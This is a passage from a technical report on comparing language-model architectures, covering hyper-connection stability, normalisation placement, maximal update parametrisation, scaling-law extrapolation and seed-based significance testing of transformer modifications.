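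Stopping early leaves an error in every layer. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) warn in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that these errors can accumulate with depth. Wang and Qiu (2026) note in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that 20 rounds may be too few for some inputs, particularly large ones. The damage is limited, however, if the algorithm ends by normalising the rows, because every row of each matrix then sums to 1, and so does every row of their product. With four streams, the entries of the product add up to 4, so no column can sum to more than 4 at any depth. Poor convergence could still distort the gradient, but it could not produce another gain of 3,000.

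Under the constraint, averaging also shrinks the differences between streams. The gain does not show this because it measures only how much a signal can grow. With two streams and mixing rows of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each layer keeps 80% of the difference, and after 24 layers less than 0.5% is left. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the mixing matrices in their trained models stayed close to the identity. The later section on components that a network learns not to use covers this case.

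If the network hardly mixes the streams, a developer may as well remove the mixing. Zhang and colleagues did this in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, keeping only the learned read and write weights. The loss was 1.561, the same as with mHC, compared with 1.579 for an ordinary residual stream. They also found that read and write weights alone gave about the same improvement as unconstrained mixing alone. A developer can therefore choose the version without mixing, whose signal gain does not depend on depth, and on this evidence lose little.

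### Outliers from the write weights

mHC's constraint applies to the mixing matrices, but the equation for the stream has a second part, the layer outputs multiplied by their write weights. In mHC a write weight is 2σ(z), where z is a number that the network computes and σ is the sigmoid function. It can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and equals 1 when z is zero.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters and 53 blocks, trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. This range caused trouble in the model because write weights above 1 repeatedly amplified the outputs of successive layers, and large outlier activations built up through the network. The developers kept the multiplier of 2 at the start of training to preserve the original behaviour, then gradually lowered it to 1 so that no write weight could exceed 1.

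Part of this problem can be worked out on paper. Zhang and colleagues derive the coefficient that scales one layer's output when it reaches the input of a later layer. It is the product of the read weights, the intervening mixing matrices and the write weights. With mHC's weight ranges and no mixing, the coefficient lies between 0 and 2n, where n is the number of streams, so the upper limit for four streams is 8. Doubly stochastic mixing leaves that limit unchanged, because an average of numbers below 2 is also below 2. Motif's change halves the limit to 4.

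The ceiling does not rise with depth, so the exponential growth that unconstrained mixing allows cannot happen here. But deeper models add more outputs, 106 in a model of 53 blocks, so the bound on their sum grows in proportion to depth. A developer could have seen from the equations that the size of the stream should be recorded at each layer, but could not have predicted from them the depth at which the outliers would become a problem, because that depends on how large the layer outputs become and how often they point the same way.

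### Normalisation before or after the addition

The original transformer normalised after the addition, and the same method explains why most developers no longer do. This arrangement, called post-norm, is x_{k+1} = Norm(x_k + F_k). Zhu and colleagues write the normalisation as a division by √(σ_i² + σ_o² + 2σ_io), where σ_i and σ_o are the standard deviations of the layer's input x_k and output F_k, and σ_io is their covariance.

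Suppose the input and output both have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated. The divisor is then √2, so each layer multiplies everything already in the stream by about 0.71. On the direct path, 1/64 of the original signal remains after 12 layers (6 blocks), and about one part in 17 million after 48 layers. The gradient on its direct path shrinks by the same factors. The rest of the gradient passes through the attention and feed-forward layers, and how much of it gets through depends on what those layers have learned.

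Deep post-norm networks can still work if each layer adds little to the residual stream. If a layer's output is a tenth as large as the stream, each layer scales the existing signal by 0.995, and 79% of it is left after 48 layers. Deep networks are fragile because they train well only as long as these outputs stay small, whereas a shallow network tolerates large ones.

Pre-norm, the usual arrangement today, normalises only the copy of the stream that enters the layer, so x_{k+1} = x_k + F_k(Norm(x_k)). The factor on the direct path is again exactly 1, but the stream can now grow. If every layer adds an independent output with variance 1, the variance after k layers is k + 1, and the typical size of the stream grows with the square root of depth. The output of the 48th layer is then about a seventh as large as the stream it joins, so the layer barely changes the stream.

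Zhu and colleagues call this representation collapse. They found that neighbouring layers in a pre-norm model with 1 billion parameters received very similar inputs, and that hyper-connections made those inputs much less similar. Pre-norm's weakness is easier to overlook than the training failures that post-norm risks in deep stacks, because the run stays stable while the added blocks contribute too little to justify their compute. Hyper-connections were an attempt to escape this trade-off by letting the network learn how strongly each layer connects to later ones, but that freedom allowed the gain to reach 3,000.

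### What the equations leave open

A bound gives the largest gain that training could produce, but the actual gain depends on the run. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections on 500 billion tokens and saw no loss spikes, while their baseline spiked often. Their parameter counts imply 32 blocks, so the model had 64 mixing matrices, more than the DeepSeek model whose loss surged after only about 63 billion tokens. Neither depth nor the length of the run explains the difference in stability. The two models also differed in architecture, data and training settings, any of which could have pushed the mixing matrices further from the identity.

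A large gain also does not necessarily ruin a model. DeepSeek's unconstrained 27-billion-parameter model recovered and beat the ordinary baseline on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues reported, including the knowledge test MMLU, where it scored 63.0 against 59.0. In a 15-billion-parameter comparison by Zhang and colleagues, removing the doubly stochastic constraint from mHC lowered the loss from 1.659 to 1.657 and raised the average benchmark score from 55.0 to 56.2. Differences this small could be noise, but a developer relying on that comparison alone would have picked the version without a limit on its gain. The support for the constraint comes from the equations and the larger run.

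The gain also leaves out part of the gradient. It is calculated as if each mixing matrix were fixed, but part of the matrix depends on the stream it multiplies. By the product rule, the derivative of M(x)x contains M(x) and a second term for how M changes with x. The column sum covers only the first term. A matrix can be doubly stochastic for every token and still change sharply from one input to the next.

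Zhang and colleagues found an instability that the bound on mHC's gain does not predict. They trained models with 230 billion parameters and 64 blocks at ten times the reference learning rate, to imitate the strain of a larger run. With mHC, the gradient norm spiked to about 1.9 million, even though the constraint holds the gain of the mixing matrices close to 1. Without the mixing, the gradient norm stayed bounded. mHC may still be stable at normal learning rates, and Motif Technologies trained an even larger model with a modified version of it. Even so, the result shows that a developer who has proved a bound for one component still has to stress-test the whole network.

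## Making small runs comparable with large ones

Comparing designs on small models can favour the wrong one even when no run fails, because settings that suit one model size may not suit another. Lechao Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, trained six-block transformers with widths from 128 to 6,144 under two rules for the learning rate. One kept the rate at 2/1024 for every model, and the other set it to 2 divided by the width. Up to a width of 1,024, the losses were almost the same, though the constant rate was perhaps slightly better. Above that width, the scaled rate gave lower losses, and the gap grew with size.

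The constant learning rate also caused a loss spike at a width of 3,072. Xiao removed the spike by normalising the queries and keys, the same change that rescued Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. This improved the larger models, but they still did worse than models with the scaled learning rate. A developer who had tried only the normalisation would have counted it as an improvement to the architecture, when part of its benefit was to compensate for a badly chosen learning rate.

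Uneven tuning can also distort a comparison between two designs. If a developer tunes the new design for weeks but takes the baseline's settings from an old paper, the new design may perform better only because it was better tuned. Tuning both at one small size removes the bias only at that size, because the best learning rate may change faster with width in one design than in the other.

### Maximal update parametrisation

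In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues published maximal update parametrisation (muP). Its rules adjust the initial weights and learning rates according to a model's width, so that the best settings for a narrow model stay close to the best for a wide one. The developer tunes the narrow model and uses the same settings for the wide one, which is known as hyperparameter transfer.

The rules follow from the sums over the width described in the previous section. Take a hidden layer of width n, whose output is

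y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n,

and suppose the entries of x have a magnitude of about 1. With random weights of a fixed size the sum would grow with √n, so initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n keep the output near 1 at every width.

Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each training step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. The direction of each change depends on the sign of the matching input entry, so in a layer of width n the effects of the n changes add up instead of cancelling, and the output moves by about ηn. With η = 0.001, the output moves by 0.26 at a width of 256 and by 8.2 at a width of 8,192, compared with an output size of about 1. To keep the movement the same at every width, the learning rate has to scale as 1/n.

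Some parameters don't need this correction. A token's embedding is one row of a matrix, so reading it involves no sum over the width, and its learning rate can stay constant. The table gives one common version of the rules for Adam.

| Part of the network | Initial weights (standard deviation) | Learning rate | Multiplier on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Constant | Constant | None |
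| Hidden matrices | 1/√width | 1/width | None |
| Final layer, which scores the possible next tokens | Constant | Constant | 1/width |
| Attention logits | No weights of their own | None | 1/key length |

The rule in the last row replaces the original transformer's division by the square root of the key length, because training aligns queries with keys, which can make their dot product grow in proportion to the key length. The change matters only if keys get longer as the model grows, and many designs instead keep the key length fixed and add more heads.

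### The coordinate check

A coordinate check tests whether a developer has implemented these rules correctly. It takes minutes and needs only a few training steps:

1. Build the design at four or more widths, for example 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, with the same depth, key length and batch size.
2. Train each version for about ten steps on the same batches.
3. After each step, record the average magnitude of the entries in every layer's output, and how far those entries have moved from their initial values on a fixed input.
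4. Plot both quantities against width on logarithmic axes, with one line per layer.

The lines should be roughly flat. If a layer's output has moved by 0.1 at a width of 256, 0.2 at 512 and 0.4 at 1,024, the movement is proportional to width, and the developer has probably forgotten to scale that layer's learning rate. A falling line means that the layer learns less as the network gets wider, which is harder to notice because training doesn't diverge. The final layer's scores are an exception at step zero, when they should shrink as width increases because the layer's weights are still unrelated to the input.

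Flat lines do not prove that the best learning rate transfers, because ten steps are too few to show how training will end. The developer should also try a range of learning rates at two or three widths and confirm that about the same rate gives the lowest loss at each width. Both designs must pass both tests for the comparison to be fair.

### Depth and length of training

The rules so far cover only width. When blocks are added, more layers contribute to the residual stream, and their changes add up too. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) compares transformers with a hybrid model called SambaY, using an extension of muP called Depth-muP. Depth-muP divides each layer's output by the square root of twice the number of blocks, and divides the learning rate by the square root of depth. Quadrupling the number of blocks halves each layer's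 output and learning rate, so each layer contributes a quarter as much change and the total stays the same.

CompleteP (Dey et al., 2025) keeps the total the same in another way, by scaling each layer's output by one over the depth and leaving the learning rate unchanged. With four times as many blocks, each layer's output is multiplied by a quarter, but its weights still move as far as in the shallow model. Under Depth-muP they move half as far, so in a very deep network they would barely leave their initial values, and each layer would behave almost like a linear function of its weights. Dey and colleagues call this lazy learning and designed CompleteP to avoid it.

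Hyperparameters also need to be adjusted for longer training. In a second experiment, Xiao compared two recipes. The first used muP with settings tuned at a width of 512 and a constant weight decay of 0.000566 per step. The second made both the learning rate and the weight decay proportional to 1/width, so the decay fell from 0.00039 at a width of 512 to 0.000033 at 6,144. The muP models performed better at small sizes but worse at large ones. Xiao trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so wider models took many more steps, whereas muP assumes that the number of steps stays constant. Over the longer runs, the constant decay shrank the weights too much. This is a plausible explanation for muP's worse results at large sizes, although the two recipes differed in more than weight decay.

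### Rules for a non-standard layer

The published rules cover the standard transformer's layers. A developer using any other layer has to work out how many terms each parameter group adds together to produce its output, whether that number grows with the model, and whether training aligns those terms.

Hyper-connections need two width-scaling rules within the same component. With four streams, the fixed part of each mixing matrix has 16 entries at any model width, so its learning rate need not change with width. The token-dependent part comes from a sum over the whole width, so it needs a correction like the final layer's. The learned write weights also change the sum over depth that Depth-muP and CompleteP control.

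Recurrent layers sum over time as well as over width. In the version of Gated DeltaNet that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmo Hybrid*, the layer stores information about past tokens in a matrix of fixed dimensions. At each token, it multiplies the matrix by a decay factor between 0 and 1, erases part of it, and adds the product of a new value and key. Without the erasure, a decay factor of 0.99 would keep a weighted sum of about 100 recent tokens, and 0.999 would keep about 1,000. The network computes the decay factor from a sum over the width. If that sum grows as the model gets wider, the factor moves towards 0 or 1, and the layer forgets almost at once or hardly at all. Developers should therefore include the decay factor and the size of the matrix's entries in a coordinate check, along with the layer's output, and repeat the check at several context lengths.

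### How much tuning small models need

A transfer rule only helps if the settings were good on the small model. Lourie and colleagues measured how much searching it takes to find good settings, using transformers with about 4 million to 268 million parameters. They drew seven settings at random for each run, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They fitted a scaling law to the best results from models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, used the 67-million and 134-million-parameter models to guide their choices, and kept the 268-million-parameter model for the final test.

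With four configurations tried at each model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. A law emerged at 64 configurations but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 gave an accurate one. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the squared error on the test model by 98%, but a law was recognisable without this step. Lourie and colleagues conclude that poor tuning explains why earlier researchers thought models below 100 million parameters were too unreliable for scaling laws.

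Small models are more sensitive to the choice of configuration. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that at least one of four random tries falls in that range is therefore about 28% at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. A developer who tries a handful of settings at each size will tend to overstate the loss of the smallest models most, and the fitted curve will look steeper than it should.

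Large models still need tuning, despite these figures. If a token averages four characters, a difference of 0.1 bits per character changes the loss by about 0.28 nats per token, which is several times the gap between most of the designs compared in this report.

The extensive search is feasible because the models are so small. Lourie and colleagues estimate that 256 runs at 4 million parameters would take 0.4% of the compute of one run at 1 billion. The same number of runs would take a quarter of that run's compute at 34 million parameters and four times that run's compute at 134 million.

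### The normalisation test and the limits of extrapolation

Lourie and colleagues tested their method on the choice between pre-norm and post-norm, which had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. They ran 128 configurations of pre-norm at each of three sizes (4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters). Because post-norm was harder to tune, they ran 511, 512 and 128 configurations of it at those sizes, respectively. The test took about as much compute as a few runs at 1 billion parameters.

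Pre-norm had the lower loss over the sizes Lourie and colleagues tested, and its runs clustered more closely around the best result as the models grew. Many post-norm runs stayed at a second, higher loss. The crossover mentioned earlier, after which post-norm would win, appeared only in the fit that gave each design its own irreducible loss (E). Both fits predicted the held-out 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the data which fit was right. They chose pre-norm because it was better near the data and easier to tune. Their choice matched the accepted answer, but they knew that answer in advance, which a developer with a new design would not.

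Their warning about extrapolation follows from how scaling laws are fitted. If the irreducible loss is known, fitting a scaling law means drawing a straight line through the logarithms of size and of the remaining loss. Suppose a developer measures four sizes, each double the last, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. If poor tuning makes the remaining loss 1% too high at the smallest size, the line is too steep, and the predicted remaining loss is about 1.1% too low at 268 million parameters and about 3.5% too low at 70 billion. A design that is hard to tune at small sizes can therefore appear to scale better than it does. This might explain the crossover predicted for post-norm, whose scaling law Lourie and colleagues thought more tuning could improve.

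In practice the irreducible loss is also unknown. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four sizes, the laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Far beyond the data, a comparison of two scaling laws depends mostly on those estimates.

### How errors in exponents move a crossover

Even with a known and equal irreducible loss, small errors in the exponents can move a predicted crossover a long way. Let C be compute, in units of the smallest test run, and suppose two designs follow

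L_A = 1.7 + 1.20 C^−0.10

L_B = 1.7 + 1.30 C^−0.12.

Design A starts 0.10 ahead, but B improves faster. Their curves cross where 1.20 C^−0.10 = 1.30 C^−0.12, so C^0.02 = 1.30/1.20 and C = (1.30/1.20)^(1/0.02), or about 55. Halving the 0.02 difference between the exponents would double the power 1/0.02 and so square the value of C at which they cross.

| Exponent of B | Difference from A | Compute at the crossover |
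|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.03 | 14 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 55 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | About 3,000 |
| 0.105 | 0.005 | About 9 million |

Suppose the developer can only run tests up to C = 10. At C = 10, B's loss is 2.686 if its exponent is 0.12 and 2.709 if its exponent is 0.11, so an error of 0.023 in one measured loss is enough to confuse a crossover at C = 55 with one at C = 3,000. The developer can say that B is catching up but not when it will overtake, and should use any remaining compute for a larger test rather than a more elaborate fit.

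Xiao tested a transformer recipe with normalised gradients, stronger weight decay and a gated feed-forward layer, which beat the standard recipe in small runs. Xiao fitted scaling laws to five runs of each recipe, up to 40 exaflops (40 × 10¹⁸ operations), and predicted that the new recipe would fall behind between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops. When Xiao trained larger models, it fell behind at 200 to 300 exaflops. Xiao could not explain the reversal, so nobody knows whether a different learning-rate rule would have prevented it.

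Crossovers can also occur as training gets longer. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares a recurrent transformer with a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly, at roughly equal compute. The recurrent model was 0.006 bits per byte worse at the smallest budget and 0.011 better at the largest. An ordinary transformer with twice the depth stayed ahead of the recurrent model at every budget, though its lead shrank from 0.014 to 0.001. These differences are measured rather than extrapolated, but they are small enough that random variation between runs matters.

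### How different architectures scale

Kaplan and colleagues found an early example of architectures scaling differently when they compared transformers with LSTMs in 2020. LSTMs are an older recurrent design that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. They predicted tokens near the start of the context about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. In 2022, Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that the best one changed with scale.

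Recurrent designs do better in more recent comparisons. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, comparing transformers with the xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM. At every level of compute they tested, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. They counted the compute used by attention, which the 6ND rule omits and the xLSTM avoids. Much of the gain appears to come from this saving. When models of both kinds were the best size for their compute, they fell close to the same curve of loss against parameters, but the xLSTM could have more parameters for the same compute. Its advantage should therefore be smaller at short context lengths, where attention uses little compute.

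The settings in that study may also have helped the xLSTM. Beck and colleagues, some of whom work at NXAI, used one training recipe for both architectures and derived it from the recipe for an earlier xLSTM model. A shared recipe simplifies the comparison but favours whichever design it happens to suit. The practice is common. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), which compares transformers, hybrids and the recurrent design Mamba, gives one learning rate for each model size, from 0.006 at 100 million parameters to 0.0003 at 3 billion.

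The ranking can also depend on the number of training tokens per parameter. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) found that two linear-attention designs beat a transformer at every size tested. The transformer did not overtake them as tokens per parameter increased, whereas the paper says such a crossover does occur in the xLSTM results. In the small models, however, the linear designs' lead shrank slightly as the ratio increased.

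In the most informative test of whether a hybrid scales better, Merrill and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid with full attention in every fourth layer, at sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The pure Gated DeltaNet model had the lowest estimated loss at small sizes, but the hybrid did better at medium and large ones, so a developer who tested only the smallest models would have picked the design that does worse at larger sizes.

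They could not show that the scaling exponents differed. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22 for all three designs, the coefficient of the data term clearly differed, at 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid at every size. They instead project that the hybrid's token saving grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but this growth comes from the fit with free exponents, so it is much less certain than the saving itself. For a budget of 10²² operations, they predict that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

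Their laws predicted the loss of much larger models well, with an error of 0.28% for both the transformer and the hybrid at 7 billion parameters and 1.69% for a transformer at 32 billion. But the 1.69% error is 0.034 in loss, about the same as the difference between the hybrid and the transformer at 7 billion. A law accurate enough to plan a run can therefore be too imprecise to choose between two designs.

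The hybrid's success at 7 billion parameters is stronger evidence. It matched the loss of the transformer Olmo 3 on web text with 35% fewer tokens. Merrill and colleagues kept the hybrid's settings as close as they could to Olmo 3's, so any bias from tuning probably worked against the hybrid.

The SambaY comparison shows the risk of ranking designs by their irreducible loss. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* treats irreducible loss as the main measure of how well a design will scale, and estimates it at 0.58 for SambaY and 0.64 for the transformer when model size and data grow together. When the models stayed at 1 billion parameters and only the data grew, the transformer's estimate was 1.82, nearly the same as the hybrids'. All the curves fitted almost perfectly, but that doesn't make the estimates reliable, because Lourie and colleagues found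 that laws with similarly close fits gave irreducible losses that varied from sample to sample. Replacing the standard parametrisation with the muP-based one also lowered the estimate, even though the architecture stayed the same.

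## Comparing a design with its baseline at rising sizes

A developer who cannot do the hundreds of training runs needed to fit a good scaling law can compare two designs directly. The developer trains both at one size under the same conditions, checks whether the difference in performance exceeds random variation, and repeats the comparison at a larger size. When outsiders have tested published improvements to the transformer this way, most have failed the comparison.

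In the first large comparison, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google reimplemented more than 40 modifications in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters. They kept the data and nearly all training settings the same, and matched either parameters or compute where they could. They trained each design once in full, and five times for an eighth as long to measure variation between runs.

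In the short runs, the baseline had a mean loss of 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Replacing its feed-forward layer with a gated version called SwiGLU lowered the loss to 2.127, an improvement of eleven standard deviations. SwiGLU has since become common. Switching the activation function to GeLU gave a loss of 2.179, which is within the noise.

Most of the modifications that Narang and colleagues tested did not help. Those that did were mostly small changes, designs that had more parameters or trained more slowly, or techniques first developed in the same codebase. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The researchers concluded that many gains probably depend on details of the implementation and do not carry over to other code or tasks.

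### The procedure

A controlled comparison has six steps:

1. Before any run starts, write down the sizes to test, the measure of success and the results that would end the test.
2. Give both designs the same data in the same order, the same number of tokens and the same number format. Match the compute per token, including the compute for attention.
3. Train the baseline with several random seeds, and the new design too. The spread between seeds is the noise floor.
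4. Divide the difference between the designs by the standard deviation between seeds.
5. Correct the result for the number of designs tested.
6. Repeat everything at a larger size, with a new baseline.

A single pair of runs can mislead even when one design leads throughout. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), one version of a 123-million-parameter model beat another at 30 checkpoints with seed 42. Runs with other seeds showed that 42 was among the best seeds for the first version and the worst for the second. The 30 comparisons were not independent, because all the checkpoints for each version came from the same run.

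If each design is trained with n seeds and the standard deviation between seeds is σ, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. The new design needs its own seeds because it may be noisier than the baseline. When Narang and colleagues changed how their models encoded word order, the baseline's standard deviation stayed at 0.005. But the standard deviation of a version with sigmoid activations rose from 0.019 to 1.152, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong.

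Testing many designs makes false differences more likely. If 19 designs are all exactly as good as the baseline and each has a 5% chance of looking different, there is a 62% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) that at least one will. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) by the number of tests. This protects against false gains but makes real ones easy to miss. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports that the benefit of replacing normalisation with a bounded function disappears above 1 billion parameters. At 3.78 billion, one comparison had a p-value of 0.042 before correction for 19 tests and 0.79 after it. With only three seeds, the benefit could still be present but too small to detect.

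### Nineteen modifications at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison at Tencent with newer designs. The paper counts 20 modifications, but one of these is the baseline. Each model had 24 blocks, a width of 2,048, about 1.2 billion parameters and inputs of 1,024 tokens. The paper gives 23 billion training tokens per run, although 44,000 steps at its stated batch size would be 46 billion.

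The score was the average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, with a mean of 0.4829 and a standard deviation of 0.0021. The highest score came from Softpick, a replacement for the softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Its z-score, the difference in units of the baseline's standard deviation, was

z = (0.4922 − 0.4829) / 0.00208 = 4.47.

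If scores follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 8 in a million runs. Multiplying by 19 gives a corrected p-value of 0.00015.

Seven of the modifications scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, six scored above that range, and six scored below it. Only the gains from Softpick and HybridNorm, which mixes pre-norm and post-norm, remained significant after the Bonferroni correction, as did five of the six losses. Sigmoid attention, which a later section covers, had the largest loss.

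| Design | Score at 1.2 billion | z | Score at 3 billion | Lead over baseline at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.4922 | +4.47 | 0.5084 | +0.0095 |
| HybridNorm | 0.4896 | +3.19 | Diverged | |
| Normalised queries and keys | 0.4882 | +2.51 | 0.5129 | +0.0139 |
| The same, with GeGLU feed-forward layers | 0.4863 | +1.60 | 0.5158 | +0.0169 |
| Baseline | 0.4829 | 0 | 0.4989 | 0 |
| Hyper-connections | 0.4626 | −9.79 | Diverged | |
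| Attention residuals | 0.4218 | −29.47 | 0.4322 | −0.0667 |
| SSMax | 0.4208 | −29.94 | Diverged | |

Single benchmarks were much noisier than the average. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on a different make of processor, the average changed by only 0.0001, but accuracy rose by 0.029 on BoolQ, a reading test, and fell by 0.021 on another test. A developer who looked only at BoolQ could have mistaken the change of hardware for a better architecture.

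### How much three seeds can prove

A z-score treats the standard deviation as known, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. The 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times it (0.001 to 0.013). The paper is also inconsistent about whether the seeds changed the order of the data. If they did not, the noise floor leaves out that source of variation.

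Student's t-test accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few runs. Comparing one new run with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.06 for Softpick and 0.11 for HybridNorm, before correcting for 19 designs. Of all the differences in the study, only the losses of sigmoid attention, SSMax and attention residuals would remain significant after the correction.

Zhao and colleagues ran Softpick with two more seeds, which scored 0.4905 and 0.4931, both above the best baseline run. A t-test comparing three seeds of Softpick with three of the baseline gave a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying this by 19, which gives 0.10, is still appropriate because they chose Softpick for extra seeds after it proved the strongest design of its type. They regard the test as unaffected by the number of designs.

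Pooling the seeds gives a better estimate of the noise. Zhao and colleagues also ran three seeds with normalised queries and keys, making nine runs in total, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.0017. If all the designs are equally noisy, the corrected p-value is about 0.01 for Softpick's three runs and 0.25 for HybridNorm's single run, so only Softpick's of the two gains remains statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that intervals based on three runs are too narrow and that more seeds could change the borderline results.

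### The repeat at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then tried 13 configurations, including the baseline, at about 3 billion parameters, with 28 blocks and a width of 3,072. They kept the number of tokens and all the training settings the same. Ten runs finished and three designs diverged.

All seven finished designs that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size did so again at 3 billion, and both failures failed again. The order of the seven changed, however, with Softpick dropping from first to sixth and the combination of normalised queries and keys with GeGLU rising from sixth to first. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 (p ≈ 0.56) between the two sizes. The correlation calculated from their published scores is −0.43, but neither value is significant with only seven designs. The seven scores at 3 billion span only 0.0075, so a different set of seeds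 could easily reorder them.

The seven positive results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Zhao and colleagues trained only one baseline at this size. If that run scored low by chance, all seven leads are too large. The average lead grew from 0.0050 to 0.0117, which could mean that the gains increase with size or that the baseline scored low. Chance alone would explain the smallest lead only if the baseline scored about 0.009 too low, more than four times the standard deviation measured at 1.2 billion. The leads are therefore probably positive, but their sizes are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the leads are positive, and leave further seeds at this size to future work.

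The study did not test any design at 3 billion parameters that had scored slightly below the baseline at 1.2 billion, so it could not have found one that overtakes the baseline between those sizes.

HybridNorm was one of the three designs that diverged, even though it had passed the Bonferroni correction at the smaller size. Zhao and colleagues ran it with three seeds, and it produced invalid numbers at steps 3,500, 2,900 and 2,800, soon after the learning rate peaked at step 2,000. SSMax, which multiplies the attention logits by a learned factor and the logarithm of the input length, failed at step 5,800. Hyper-connections lasted until step 18,300, so they would have passed a 10,000-step stability test.

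HybridNorm failed in all three runs, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation, but the failures alone do not establish the cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to post-norm, which they say makes the variance of activations grow with depth. Their evidence is that the size of the gradient stayed in the baseline's normal range until shortly before each failure, but they do not report the activations. Post-norm resets the residual stream to a standard size after each addition, which should limit the growth in variance.

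The learning rate is another possible cause. The larger models have only four more blocks, but they are 1.5 times as wide and used the same learning rate of 0.0003. The argument behind maximal update parametrisation implies that each step then moves a hidden layer's output about 1.5 times as far. Running one model with a lower learning rate and another with 28 blocks at the old width would help separate the two explanations.

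### Altered implementations

Several designs that Zhao and colleagues tested differ from the published versions. For example, *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) defines the weight of a token with score x as max(eˣ − 1, 0), divided by the sum of |eˣ − 1| over all tokens. Zhao and colleagues take the ordinary softmax weight, subtract one over the number of tokens, and set negative results to zero. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the published formula gives weights of 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0, and the altered one gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0.

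Zuhri and colleagues found that their own version did worse against the softmax model at the larger size. At 340 million parameters, its training loss was within 0.004 of the softmax model's. At 1.8 billion, the gap was 0.12, and its accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks. The most successful design in the Tencent study shares that version's name but uses an altered formula. The Tencent result supports the altered formula, but does not show that the published one works at 1.2 billion parameters.

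In *HybridNorm*, Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) normalise queries, keys and values inside attention, and they credit this step with making training more stable. Zhao and colleagues' description of HybridNorm replaces the step with ordinary pre-norm. Zhuo and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, and both finished ahead of pre-norm. But these models had only 16 blocks, so the published version could still fail at 28 blocks.

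SSMax may have been poorly initialized. Zhao and colleagues write that its multiplier on the logits starts at about 8.3 and that this matches the baseline's scaling of 0.125, but 0.125 is close to the reciprocal of 8.3. If the code follows their description, attention began training with logits at least eight times too large, which could have contributed to both the low score and the divergence.

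Attention residuals replace the residual stream's plain sum with a learned weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. Zhao and colleagues say they checked their code line by line against the original paper. Their formula divides the scores that determine the weights by the square root of the width (about 45), but the formula in *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) does not. With this division, the same change in the learned parameters moves the scores about 45 times less, so the network may be slow to learn which layers to favour. The 80-billion-parameter model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a block version of attention residuals, so at least one developer has found a form of the design worth using at a much larger size.

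Zhao and colleagues tested a version of hyper-connections that keeps one ordinary stream and adds a slowly changing average of layer outputs. They left out the learned mixing of streams because their codebase did not give the component access to each layer's input, so their result does not test the mixing matrices analysed earlier in this report.

They also write that DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, used hyper-connections, and that the design's reported gains come from that scale. Zhu and colleagues in fact reported gains in models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The claim that V3 used hyper-connections also appears to be a mistake, since DeepSeek's later papers do not support it. A year after V3, Xie and colleagues present hyper-connections as recent work by others that needs a constraint to be stable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adding the constrained version to strengthen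 conventional residual connections.

### One recipe for every design

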